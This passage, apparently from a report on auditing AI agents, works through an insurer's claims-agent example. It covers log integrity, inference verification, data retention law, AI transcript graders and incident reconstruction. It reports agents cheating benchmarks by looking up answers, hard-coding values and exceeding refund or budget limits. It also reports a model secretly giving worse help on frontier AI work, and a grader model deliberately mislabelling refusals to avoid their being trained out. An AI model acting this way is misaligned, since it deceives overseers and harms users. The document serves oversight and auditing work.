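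Nian and colleagues point out that the trail records a model's life cycle rather than an agent's run. It has entry types for fine-tuning and deployment but none for an agent's retries or for handing a task to another agent. The insurer would therefore need both the trail and the transcript.

The design also covers evidence that companies want to keep private. A company can publish a signed pointer to an entry in its private log, with a few harmless details and hashes of the relevant files. Suppose the developer withholds the agent's full reasoning trace but sends the insurer a hash of it with each answer. If an investigator later obtains the trace, she can use the hash to check whether it is the one the developer held on the night of the refusal.

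### Commitments and secret rules

If a text includes a random number to prevent guessing, its hash can serve as a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the text without revealing it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) brought commitments into the legal debate about automated decisions. An organization can commit to its decision rule before applying it to anyone, so if a court later orders disclosure, the organization cannot substitute a more defensible rule.

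They combined this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the insurer wants to keep its fraud-scoring formula secret because fraudsters would exploit it. It could commit to the formula and then prove that this formula, applied to this claim, gives 0.83. The claimant would know that the insurer had not invented a special rule for her, without learning the formula.

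Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from society and not from the code. This is a good objection to relying on such proofs for fairness, since an insurer could commit to a discriminatory formula and then correctly prove that it had applied the formula to everyone.

### Proving which model produced an output

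Extending the idea to language models is much harder. The insurer's log names an exact model version, but the insurer is relying on what the developer told it. *Sable* (2026) explains that a customer who receives text from a hosted model cannot tell which model wrote it or whether the provider used a cheaper, less precise copy. Verifiable inference, also called provable inference, means supplying an output with evidence that a stated model produced it from a given input.

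Zero-knowledge proofs would give the strongest evidence, but they take a lot of computation. According to *Sable*, earlier systems proved the output of models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a method that proves only a sample of the computation took 94.8 seconds for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, when the context was 8 tokens long, and 99.0 seconds when it was 16. A token is a word or part of a word, and the travel agent's transcript might run to 50,000. Most of the proving time depends on the size of the model, so a provider can spread that time over many requests by covering them with one proof. In *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI notes that proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but that the gap has been closing over the past two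 years.

Cheaper methods give weaker evidence or require more trust:

- **Spot checks.** *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to the whole computation in a Merkle tree and then reveal a few randomly chosen parts.
- **Light commitments.** Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, report a scheme that adds 0.97% to the provider's running time for the model LLaMA2 and costs the customer 0.12%.
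- **Fingerprints.** The provider stores a compressed sample of the model's internal activity for later comparison. The research program MATS lists a method of this kind that almost perfectly detects a model running at reduced, 4-bit precision from two output tokens.
- **Trusted hardware.** A chip can attest which software and model it has loaded. FAR.AI cautions that customers have to trust the manufacturer, that protection against physical attacks is limited, and that current versions generally do not suit the largest models.
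- **Recomputation.** Another party runs the model again and compares the outputs. Small numerical differences between runs can change a word, and every later word with it.

Spot checks are better for monitoring a provider's general conduct than for settling a dispute over one refusal. If each check has a 10% chance of exposing a substituted model, 50 independent checks have a chance of $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5%, of exposing a provider that always substitutes the model. A claimant has only one decision to check, so the chance of exposing a substitution is just 10%.

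In *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic planned to build a prototype of provable inference by 30 September 2026. The prototype would tie each output to a particular set of weights, the numerical parameters of the model, mainly to help guard against sophisticated attackers secretly modifying a model after training. In an October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) reported that the prototype runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from specific weights. The company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless glitch. It now prefers the term "inference verification", because a strict proof is only one way to achieve the goal. This is real progress, but the update describes a safeguard for Anthropic's own use, and the insurer would need evidence that it could check for itself.

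Even proof of which weights were used would not reveal a modified prompt, because changing the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Fable would silently give worse help with developing frontier language models. The possible methods included modifying the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to passing such requests visibly to another model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove more than which weights were used, including that the provider used the hidden prompts it had committed to, while keeping the weights secret.

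### Missing and false entries

A log that passes every check can still be incomplete. Aegis does not cover tool calls that bypass its software, so if the travel agent had refused the claim through such a call, the chain would be valid but would not include the refusal. Sequence numbers reveal when somebody has removed an entry from the middle of the log, but not when an event was never recorded. Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for about eleven months, and a hash chain over the review queue would have passed every test during that time.

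To find missing entries, an auditor needs records from elsewhere. The developer has its own list of requests from the insurer, and the email server has a list of messages sent. If the developer counted 11 model calls for a run and the insurer's log contains 9, somebody has to explain the other two. The insurer could also put the log entry's number and hash in the refusal email as a signed receipt. The claimant would then have evidence that the entry existed, so the insurer could not deny it.

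An entry can also be false from the start. The server's clock may be wrong, or the claims system may report success when the update failed. A handler may click "approve" without opening the file, and the log will then record an approval that involved no review. Hashing does not prevent or reveal any of this, but a deposit limits when somebody could have written the false entry. If the insurer produces a handler's approval dated Sunday at 2.40, but the log that matches the 3.00 deposit does not contain it, the insurer added the entry later.

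## How long to keep logs and how to protect the people in them

Even a tamper-evident log is useless once somebody has deleted it. Suppose the claimant spends the summer recovering and doesn't complain about the refusal of 14 June until early November. The insurer still has its transcript, but the entry for the refusal contains only a summary of the model's reasoning trace and a request number for getting the full trace from the developer. The developer deleted its copy in mid-July, 30 days after the run, as its terms allowed. Even if it sent the insurer a hash of the trace at the time, the insurer now has no trace to compare with it.

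The deletion also prevents an investigator from checking the insurer's log against the developer's copy. Billing records may still show how many calls the agent made in June, but not what those calls contained.

The two companies could avoid this by keeping everything indefinitely, but the log is full of other people's medical letters. Most of those people will never dispute a decision, and keeping records for longer leaves more of them exposed to thieves, curious employees and opposing lawyers.

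### What model suppliers keep

An insurer usually reaches a model through an API, which lets its software send requests to the developer's. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default so that it can look for abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days, but its more recent *API and data retention* says the company keeps no conversation content by default except for its most capable models. Many businesses instead buy access through the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft or Amazon, whose terms then also matter. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sets out its terms in *Data retention*.

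| Service | Usual retention of prompts and responses | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect others from harm |
| Anthropic API, most models | None by default, or up to 30 days, depending on the document | Flagged content up to 2 years, and the scores from automated safety checks up to 7 |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties |
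| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | None by default for customers with a master agreement |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model: none for some, up to 30 days for Fable | Customers can block any model that requires retention |
| Microsoft Foundry | A sample of suspicious traffic, with no stated period | None for customers approved for modified monitoring |

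The longest periods in the table apply only when there are signs that a customer has broken the supplier's rules. An insurer that wrongly refuses a travel claim would probably not trigger them, so the supplier would delete its traffic on the normal schedule. Some suppliers provide logs for the customer's compliance staff but may not keep them any longer. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and tells customers who want them for longer to download them continuously.

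A company can also ask for zero data retention, under which the supplier stores neither prompts nor responses after answering. Even then, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse. Google removes the content and anything that identifies the user before it writes the log entry, which leaves a record marked "sanitized". But if the customer's software uses Google Search to support its answers, Google stores the prompts and output for 30 days.

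Zero retention keeps another company from storing the claimant's medical letter, but it may make a full investigation impossible, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. If the insurer signs a zero-retention contract and also accepts summaries in place of full reasoning traces, nobody will be able to read the full trace behind the refusal, even the next day.

### Security monitoring and customer-held logs

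In 2026 some developers began to restrict zero retention for security reasons. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. In June the company therefore began to require 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular.

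In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described a different approach, in which the text stays in storage that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated software searches related conversations for signs of misuse and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any alert. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar plan, in which companies can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and alerts go to their own staff. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

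Under either plan, the insurer could keep the data longer than 30 days because it controls the storage. But neither company promises that this data will include full reasoning traces. The insurer would also hold the only copy, which makes it more important to deposit the log's hashes elsewhere.

### Minimum periods in law

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, mainly those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires a system's provider to keep the logs for at least six months. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for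 deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and the period must suit the system's purpose, so six months may not be enough.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* covers the parts of the Act that contain the three articles.

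The travel claims agent would probably fall outside these rules even in 2028. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not travel claims. If the agent did count as high-risk, the insurer would probably be its provider as well as its deployer, since it assembled the agent for its own use. The company that supplied the underlying model would then have no duty under these articles to keep the reasoning trace. Insurers may also have to follow record-keeping rules from financial services law, because the Act requires regulated financial institutions to keep their AI logs with the documents they must already keep under that law.

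California has a much longer minimum for employment decisions. Since 1 October 2025, employers have had to keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The previous period was two years, and the new one also applies to hiring firms that act for an employer, as J. J. Keller notes. The employer should therefore still have the record if a rejected applicant complains in month five, although the rule doesn't require the employer's model supplier to keep a copy.

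### The duty to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits personal data to what a company needs for a stated purpose, and lets the company keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Health data, such as the doctor's letter, gets extra protection. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the insurer has to choose one and be able to justify it. The AI Act leaves these duties in place, apart from specific exceptions, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's six-month minimums also do not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

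The GDPR eases this conflict in two ways. It lets a company refuse to erase data that it must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. It also lets the claimant ask the insurer to keep data that the insurer no longer needs, if she needs it for her own claim. She would have to know the data exists and ask before the insurer deletes it.

The insurer would find it much easier to justify a retention period tied to a known deadline than keeping every transcript indefinitely in case one matters some day. In England, for example, people generally have six years to sue for breach of contract. That is a good reason to keep the record of a refusal for six years, but a weaker one for a claim the insurer paid in full.

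### The New York Times case

A court can also override a retention policy in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the people in the logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to train AI models. The Times and other publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copied passages and feared that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

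The order affected people with free and personal paid ChatGPT accounts and businesses that used the API without a zero-retention agreement. They were not parties to the lawsuit, and when one user asked to intervene, Judge Wang refused. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

In a second dispute in the case, the publishers sought a random sample of 20 million older ChatGPT conversations, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had proposed that sample size, but then asked to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

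The judges had a reasonable argument for the full sample. OpenAI argued that its use of the articles was fair, and conversations without copied text could help test that defence. The judges also noted that identifying details had been removed, that the court had limited who could read the material, and that the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held. But a conversation can identify somebody without naming her, for instance if she describes a rare illness, her job and the town where she lives. The insurer's old transcripts would pose the same risk if they became evidence in somebody else's lawsuit.

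### Holding some records for longer

The May 2025 order was an unusually broad legal hold, which is an instruction to suspend deletion during a dispute. When the claimant complains, the insurer could use a much narrower one that keeps her transcript, the policy wording and version 14 of the agent's instructions, but no one else's claim. It should send the same instruction to the developer at once. A hold in November would be too late to save the reasoning trace, which would already have been deleted.

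Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation requires it. The default therefore has to be longer than people usually take to complain, which the insurer can estimate from past complaints. If one complaint in ten arrives more than six months after the decision, an insurer that keeps logs for only six months will lose the evidence for one disputed decision in ten.

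They also suggest longer periods where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. The insurer could keep refusals for six years and approvals for six months. At a million decisions a day and 200 kilobytes each, keeping every full transcript for six years would take about 438 terabytes. If 5% of decisions are refusals, the shorter period for approvals would reduce that to about 57 terabytes, and the insurer would delete 95% of each day's transcripts after six months.

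This policy would make it harder to investigate discrimination. To test whether foreign-sounding names affect decisions, an auditor has to compare refusals with approvals, and after six months there would be no approvals left. The insurer could keep a random sample of approvals for the full six years, which would still allow the comparison with much less risk to privacy. It would have to draw the sample before anyone complained, because a later selection could favour the insurer.

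None of this recovers a reasoning trace that the insurer never had. The developer could send the insurer the full trace in encrypted form and decrypt it only for an investigator. The insurer could then keep the trace for six years without being able to read it, but the developer would have to keep the key for just as long.

### Removing names and destroying keys

Access controls interfere least with a later audit because they leave the text intact. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations the company retains for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Microsoft requires a manager's approval before a reviewer opens a flagged conversation. These measures protect people from curious employees, but a court can still order a company to produce the text.

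Redaction removes sensitive details, but it can also remove evidence. If the insurer blacks out the old back injury in the doctor's letter, nobody can later judge whether the agent was right to treat it as a pre-existing condition. If it removes names, an auditor cannot test whether they affected decisions. Redaction also interferes with replay, in which an investigator runs the same model version on the logged inputs to see whether it gives the same output. If the model gives a different output for the redacted letter, the redaction might be the cause. These are further reasons to redact only the copy that goes to an outsider.

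The insurer could instead replace the claimant's name with a code throughout the log and store the list of names and codes separately, where few employees would need access to it. An auditor could then search thousands of claims without learning whose they were, and the insurer could still find the claimant's record if she complained. This is called pseudonymization. The GDPR still treats the result as personal data because the list can link it back to her. The software would also have to replace her name inside the letter, where it might miss a misspelling or a relative's name. To replay the decision exactly, the insurer would need the original text, which it could restore from the list only if the software had recorded every change.

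The insurer can encrypt each claim with a separate key, then delete the claim by destroying its key when the retention period ends. This makes every copy of the claim unreadable at once, including old backups that would be awkward to edit. The keys must be separate because destroying a shared one would erase other people's records too. The method fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key.

The drawback for an audit is that a key destroyed by mistake cannot be recovered. An insurer that destroys the key after receiving the complaint has destroyed evidence, just as if it had deleted the file. The log should therefore record who destroyed each key and when, and software should block the destruction of any key under a legal hold.

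Some evidence can survive the destruction of a key. If the insurer kept a hash of the doctor's letter, and the claimant still has the exact file she uploaded, an auditor can hash her copy and confirm that it is the document the agent received. If the insurer added a random number before hashing, this check works only if it kept that number too. The auditor can't recover the reasoning trace this way, because the claimant never had a copy.

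### Keeping statistics instead of transcripts

A company can also study its logs in bulk and keep only the results. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, uses a language model to write a short description of each conversation that leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and the model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that represent too few users, then checks the remaining summaries for private information. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, it reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

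A similar system at the insurer might show that medical refusals doubled after version 14 of the agent's instructions came into use. The insurer could keep that finding for years without keeping any medical letters. But the finding would not show whether the agent had misread this claimant's letter. The minimum group size would also hide a fault that affected only five customers. If the insurer had deleted the transcripts, an auditor could not check the summaries against them or use them to answer a question that nobody had thought of at the time.

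## Finding problematic decisions in a large log

The insurer can use the travel claimant's complaint to find the exact transcript, but it has no such lead for most bad decisions. An insurer whose systems make a million decisions a day can learn of a bad one from a complaint, an outside alert, a routine sample of the log, or software that scans the whole log.

Complaints come only from people who notice a mistake and have the energy to object. A customer who believes the refusal email won't complain, and neither will one the agent overpaid. The developer might alert the insurer that one model version misreads scanned letters, or security researchers might report a flaw, as they did with EchoLeak. The insurer then knows what to search for, but it may have already deleted the logs, and outsiders are unlikely to spot a fault in the insurer's own instructions.

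A random sample can reveal faults that nobody has reported and show how common they are, but it usually misses rare ones. A full scan, like the one Anthropic ran on 481 million transcripts in 2026, can find rare faults, but it mostly finds the kinds that somebody has described to the software, and it raises false alarms.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the insurer's staff read 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of finding no failures is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance is about 5% when $p$ is 0.1%, and smaller when $p$ is higher. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly $3/n$ after $n$ results with no failures.

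At a million decisions a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 bad ones. If a fault affects one decision in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including a case. Staff would have to read about 300,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The calculation behind the 0.1% limit assumes that staff recognise every bad decision they read. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

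Stratified sampling makes better use of their time. The insurer divides the log into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. If 5% of decisions are refusals, a plain sample of 3,000 contains only about 150 of them. Staff could instead read 1,500 refusals and 1,500 approvals. Say they find 30 bad refusals (2%) and 3 bad approvals (0.2%). The overall failure rate is not 33 in 3,000, or 1.1%, because the sample contains far more refusals than the log does. Each rate has to count in proportion to its group's share of all decisions:

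$$0.05 \times 2\% + 0.95 \times 0.2\% = 0.29\%.$$

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling more heavily from important but uncommon categories, such as mental health crises in a chatbot's logs. It also suggests looking at runs with error messages and at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. The insurer might look for refusals in which the agent never opened the doctor's letter.

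### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose that 100 of the ten million transcripts from ten days are bad, and that the insurer scans them all with a detector that catches 95% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. It finds 95 of the 100 bad transcripts but also flags about 10,000 good ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

A two-stage scan can make this manageable. A second, more careful and slower reviewer, probably a stronger model with fuller instructions, reads only the transcripts the first one flagged. If it keeps 95% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones, staff receive about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms, which they can read in a few days. The second stage misses another five cases, and may do worse than these figures suggest if the same transcripts mislead both reviewers.

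The second reviewer sees only what the first one flags, so the first stage should err towards flagging too much. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for rare, serious events such as an agent deleting a database. The scan for such events should aim to avoid misses, because people can easily discard false alarms.

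A simple word search takes little compute but may miss too much for a first stage. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which an agent had refused its task. This found a few cases, but models refused in many different words, and some clear refusals contained none of the expected phrases. The researchers switched to a language model that read each whole transcript.

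### Tools for reading transcripts

Several organisations now use language models to review transcripts in bulk. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used the models to look for agents cheating on its tests, because it had too many transcripts for people to read.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, summarises transcripts, groups similar ones and answers questions about them. Transluce describes an "analysis plan" in which an investigator can combine database queries, which are fast and give the same result every time, with steps in which a language model reads the results. The insurer could query for medical refusals under version 14 of the agent's instructions and then have a model read only those. The plan is an ordinary program, so another investigator can inspect it and run it again.

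Inspect Scout is an open-source tool that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with the company Meridian Labs. Its users write "scanners", which search transcripts for a fixed pattern or ask a language model a question about them. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can import transcripts from several common logging systems, split long ones into pieces, and compare a scanner's answers with human-assigned labels.

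Dubois and colleagues advise users to make a scanner explain its answer before giving it and cite the relevant lines of the transcript, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there. They also found that a scanner may start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it. The insurer's scanner, for example, could start deciding the travel claim, so the insurer should tell it plainly that the claim is over and its job is to grade the agent.

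### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

Transcripts can show a great deal that test scores don't. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on nine models, using nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then used Docent to have GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks.

They looked for six kinds of behaviour: breaking an instruction, misusing a tool, recovering from a mistake, checking an answer, meeting an obstacle in the test environment, and cheating. For each, they started with a simple question and refined it into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript showed the behaviour. For example, on a web research benchmark, an agent misused a tool if it repeated the same failed navigation step without changing its approach.

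The inspection uncovered eight cases on that benchmark in which agents found the answer in a published dataset or paper instead of doing the research. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. In a simulation of airline customer service, one agent refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Under pass-or-fail scoring, such an agent gets the same score as one that gives up without spending anything.

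On three of the benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether the agents would have succeeded otherwise without fixing the problem and restarting each run from the point of failure. They also discovered that the official example agent for the airline benchmark had some of the test tasks in its instructions, so they discarded its scores after spending about $1,000 on the runs.

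People checked samples of the flagged transcripts for three of the rubrics and agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags, a share called precision. The researchers did not measure recall, the share of all real cases that the reader catches, because looking for missed cases in long transcripts is much harder. More than eight agents may therefore have looked up answers.

Kirgis and colleagues later examined the airline benchmark with 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger models did worse. AI reviewers received the instructions, the transcript and the official answer, but not the score, and people checked their conclusions. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed, for instance because the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. When the researchers removed them, the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of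 five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An insurer that finds a cluster of "wrong" decisions should check its own rules before concluding that the agent made a mistake.

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that 68% of 2,334 airline records from the leaderboard listed the grading software's actions as if the agent had taken them. To grade a run, the software replayed the correct actions through the same program the agent had used, which added them to the list of the agent's actions. In 58 records, the list showed the complete correct sequence even though the agent had made no tool calls. Liu could separate the agent's actions from the software's only because the raw logs of the agent's tool calls had survived.

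Liu also found that the software had graded only 51% of one general-purpose agent's runs and stored the rest as failures. Grading every run raised the agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the tasks Liu examined. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings in October 2026, but left the archived data unchanged. In the insurer's log, "failed review" and "never reviewed" should be separate values.

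### Checking an AI grader against people

Before the insurer trusts an AI grader's counts, it needs to know how often the grader is wrong. Dubois and colleagues recommend running the grader, drawing a stratified sample of its results, and having people label the same transcripts, ideally without seeing the grader's answers. The sample has to include transcripts that the grader did not flag, so that the insurer can find problems the grader missed. Kirgis and colleagues add that the sample should exclude transcripts used to refine the rubric. The insurer also has to repeat the check whenever it changes the grader's model.

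In such a check, the refusal scanner gave the same label as a researcher in 99% of 400 validation samples, using four categories. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so an insurer should expect lower agreement on whether an agent read a doctor's letter reasonably. The insurer would also need several people to label each case, because they will disagree with each other.

Simple agreement is misleading when faults are rare. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a detector judged whether agents had genuinely verified their work, and a human reviewer answered "no" for 75 of 81 transcripts. A detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

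$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The detector scored 0.29, which is weak, and even that may be flattering. The reviewer could see the automatic labels, and for 67 of the 90 transcripts in the review had confirmed them all in one step.

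Once the insurer knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the grader's count. If the grader flags a share $f$ of all transcripts, catches a share $s$ of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the good ones, the true failure rate is

$$r = \frac{f - a}{s - a}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and it works poorly for rare faults. In the scan of ten million transcripts, the detector flagged 0.10095%, and the formula correctly gives 100 bad transcripts if the insurer knows the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%. If the insurer believes the rate is 0.099%, the formula gives about 205. A few hundred human labels cannot measure a rate that precisely, so for rare faults the insurer has to count the cases people have confirmed.

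Missed cases are even harder to count. The detector missed five transcripts among the nearly ten million it did not flag, and a sample small enough to review would almost certainly miss them too. The insurer could add artificial bad transcripts to the log and measure how many the detector flags, although real faults may be less obvious than invented ones.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

Results from 2026 studies vary widely. In *AgentCheck* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had noticed faults that researchers had deliberately introduced. The model agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.78 and 0.72 with the model, and 0.75 between the annotators).

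By contrast, the reviewer in *BenchShield* (2026) did worse than a coin toss at identifying reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. It missed 65% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. It had the task, the transcript and the result, but no records from the computer on which the test ran, and *BenchShield* concludes that the transcript alone does not contain enough evidence. For the same reason, a reviewer at the insurer should receive the policy wording and the claims database's own records along with the agent's transcript.

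Reviewers can also be too trusting. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that they relied too heavily on signs that the user in the transcript was satisfied and often dismissed cheating as poor engineering. Stronger models may make the second mistake less often, since *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor is better at distinguishing reward hacking from honest failure.

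A reviewer may notice a fault and still fail to report it usefully. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. People read all the test conversations and compared their findings with the agent's automatic quality check. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 defects and the check flagged nothing. By the rule of three, its true catch rate for such defects is probably no higher than 13%.

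The AI judge behind the check had detected many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order. But its form had only three categories, none of them suitable, and it filed 113 of those notes under "brand voice". The form had no effect on the final pass-or-fail decision, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed tests. The company could fix much of this without a better model by adding the missing categories and connecting them to the alarm.

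Having two models review the same decisions can help people choose which ones to check. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), models from two companies independently labelled 150 transcripts and disagreed on 74. People then reviewed every disagreement. They also reviewed a stratified sample of 30 agreements, because two models can make the same mistake.

A grader may also give a false label even when its reasoning identifies the correct one. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 18 transcripts of a model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such behaviour out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its answers. When the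 prompt said that "compliant" transcripts would be used this way instead, the figure fell to 16.7%. In some reasoning traces, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label because of its consequences.

Other companies' models made far fewer such errors, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. The insurer can add "unable to judge" as an option and leave the consequences of a label out of the grader's instructions. It can also have the grader label the same transcripts under different stated consequences and check whether the labels change.

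## Reconstructing what happened

The transcript of a disputed decision gives an investigator only one company's account of it. Suppose the travel claimant complains on Monday 15 June, the day after the refusal, while all the logs still exist. The insurer has the transcript, the developer has a list of model calls and the full reasoning trace, and a third company, which hosts the insurer's database of medical histories, has a log of queries. Nian and colleagues consider this division of records normal for systems that span several suppliers, where no single party may hold the complete trace.

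### From complaint to timeline

The investigator starts by preserving the evidence. The insurer suspends deletion for run 58213 and asks the other two companies to do the same. The investigator makes a working copy of the log and checks it against the hash the insurer deposited at 3.00 on Sunday. She also collects material that could soon change. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents by learning from their failures, assembles a package for each confirmed failure, containing the transcript, the tool results, the instructions and tool definitions the model had, and any recent changes to those instructions or definitions. For the travel claim, the investigator would need version 14 of the agent's instructions, the differences from version 13, and a copy of the claimant's database record.

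Next she joins the logs, which is easy if every system has copied the same code, called a correlation identifier, into its entries for the run. *MAS-Lab* (2026), a framework for testing systems made of several agents, uses such identifiers to link events from separate components into one trace. It also logs the policy decision when a rule blocks a tool call, so an investigator doesn't have to guess why the call is missing. At the insurer, the developer's request numbers connect each model call to the run. The database company's log includes the run number only if the insurer's software sent it with the query. Otherwise she has to match entries by content and time, which may fail if two runs looked up the same customer within a few seconds.

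The companies' clocks may also disagree. One log may use UTC and another British summer time, which is an hour ahead, and a clock can simply be wrong. The investigator can estimate the error from any exchange that both sides logged. If the insurer's software sent a query at $t_1$ and received the answer at $t_4$ by its own clock, and the database received the query at $t_2$ and answered at $t_3$ by its clock, then the database clock is ahead by

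$$\theta = \frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2}.$$

Suppose the insurer's log shows the query leaving at 02:41:10.0 and the answer arriving at 02:41:10.4, while the database log shows the query arriving at 02:41:06.1 and the answer leaving at 02:41:06.3. The formula gives −4.0 seconds, so the database clock is 4 seconds behind the insurer's. The messages spent a total of 0.2 seconds in transit, and the estimate can be wrong by at most half of that, or 0.1 seconds.

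A four-second difference between clocks can reverse the apparent order of events. By the insurer's clock, the agent refused the claim at 02:41:37, and an overnight update corrected the claimant's record at 02:41:39. The database log puts the correction at 02:41:35, so the agent seems to have ignored a correction made two seconds before the refusal.

The investigator can now put the main events in order:

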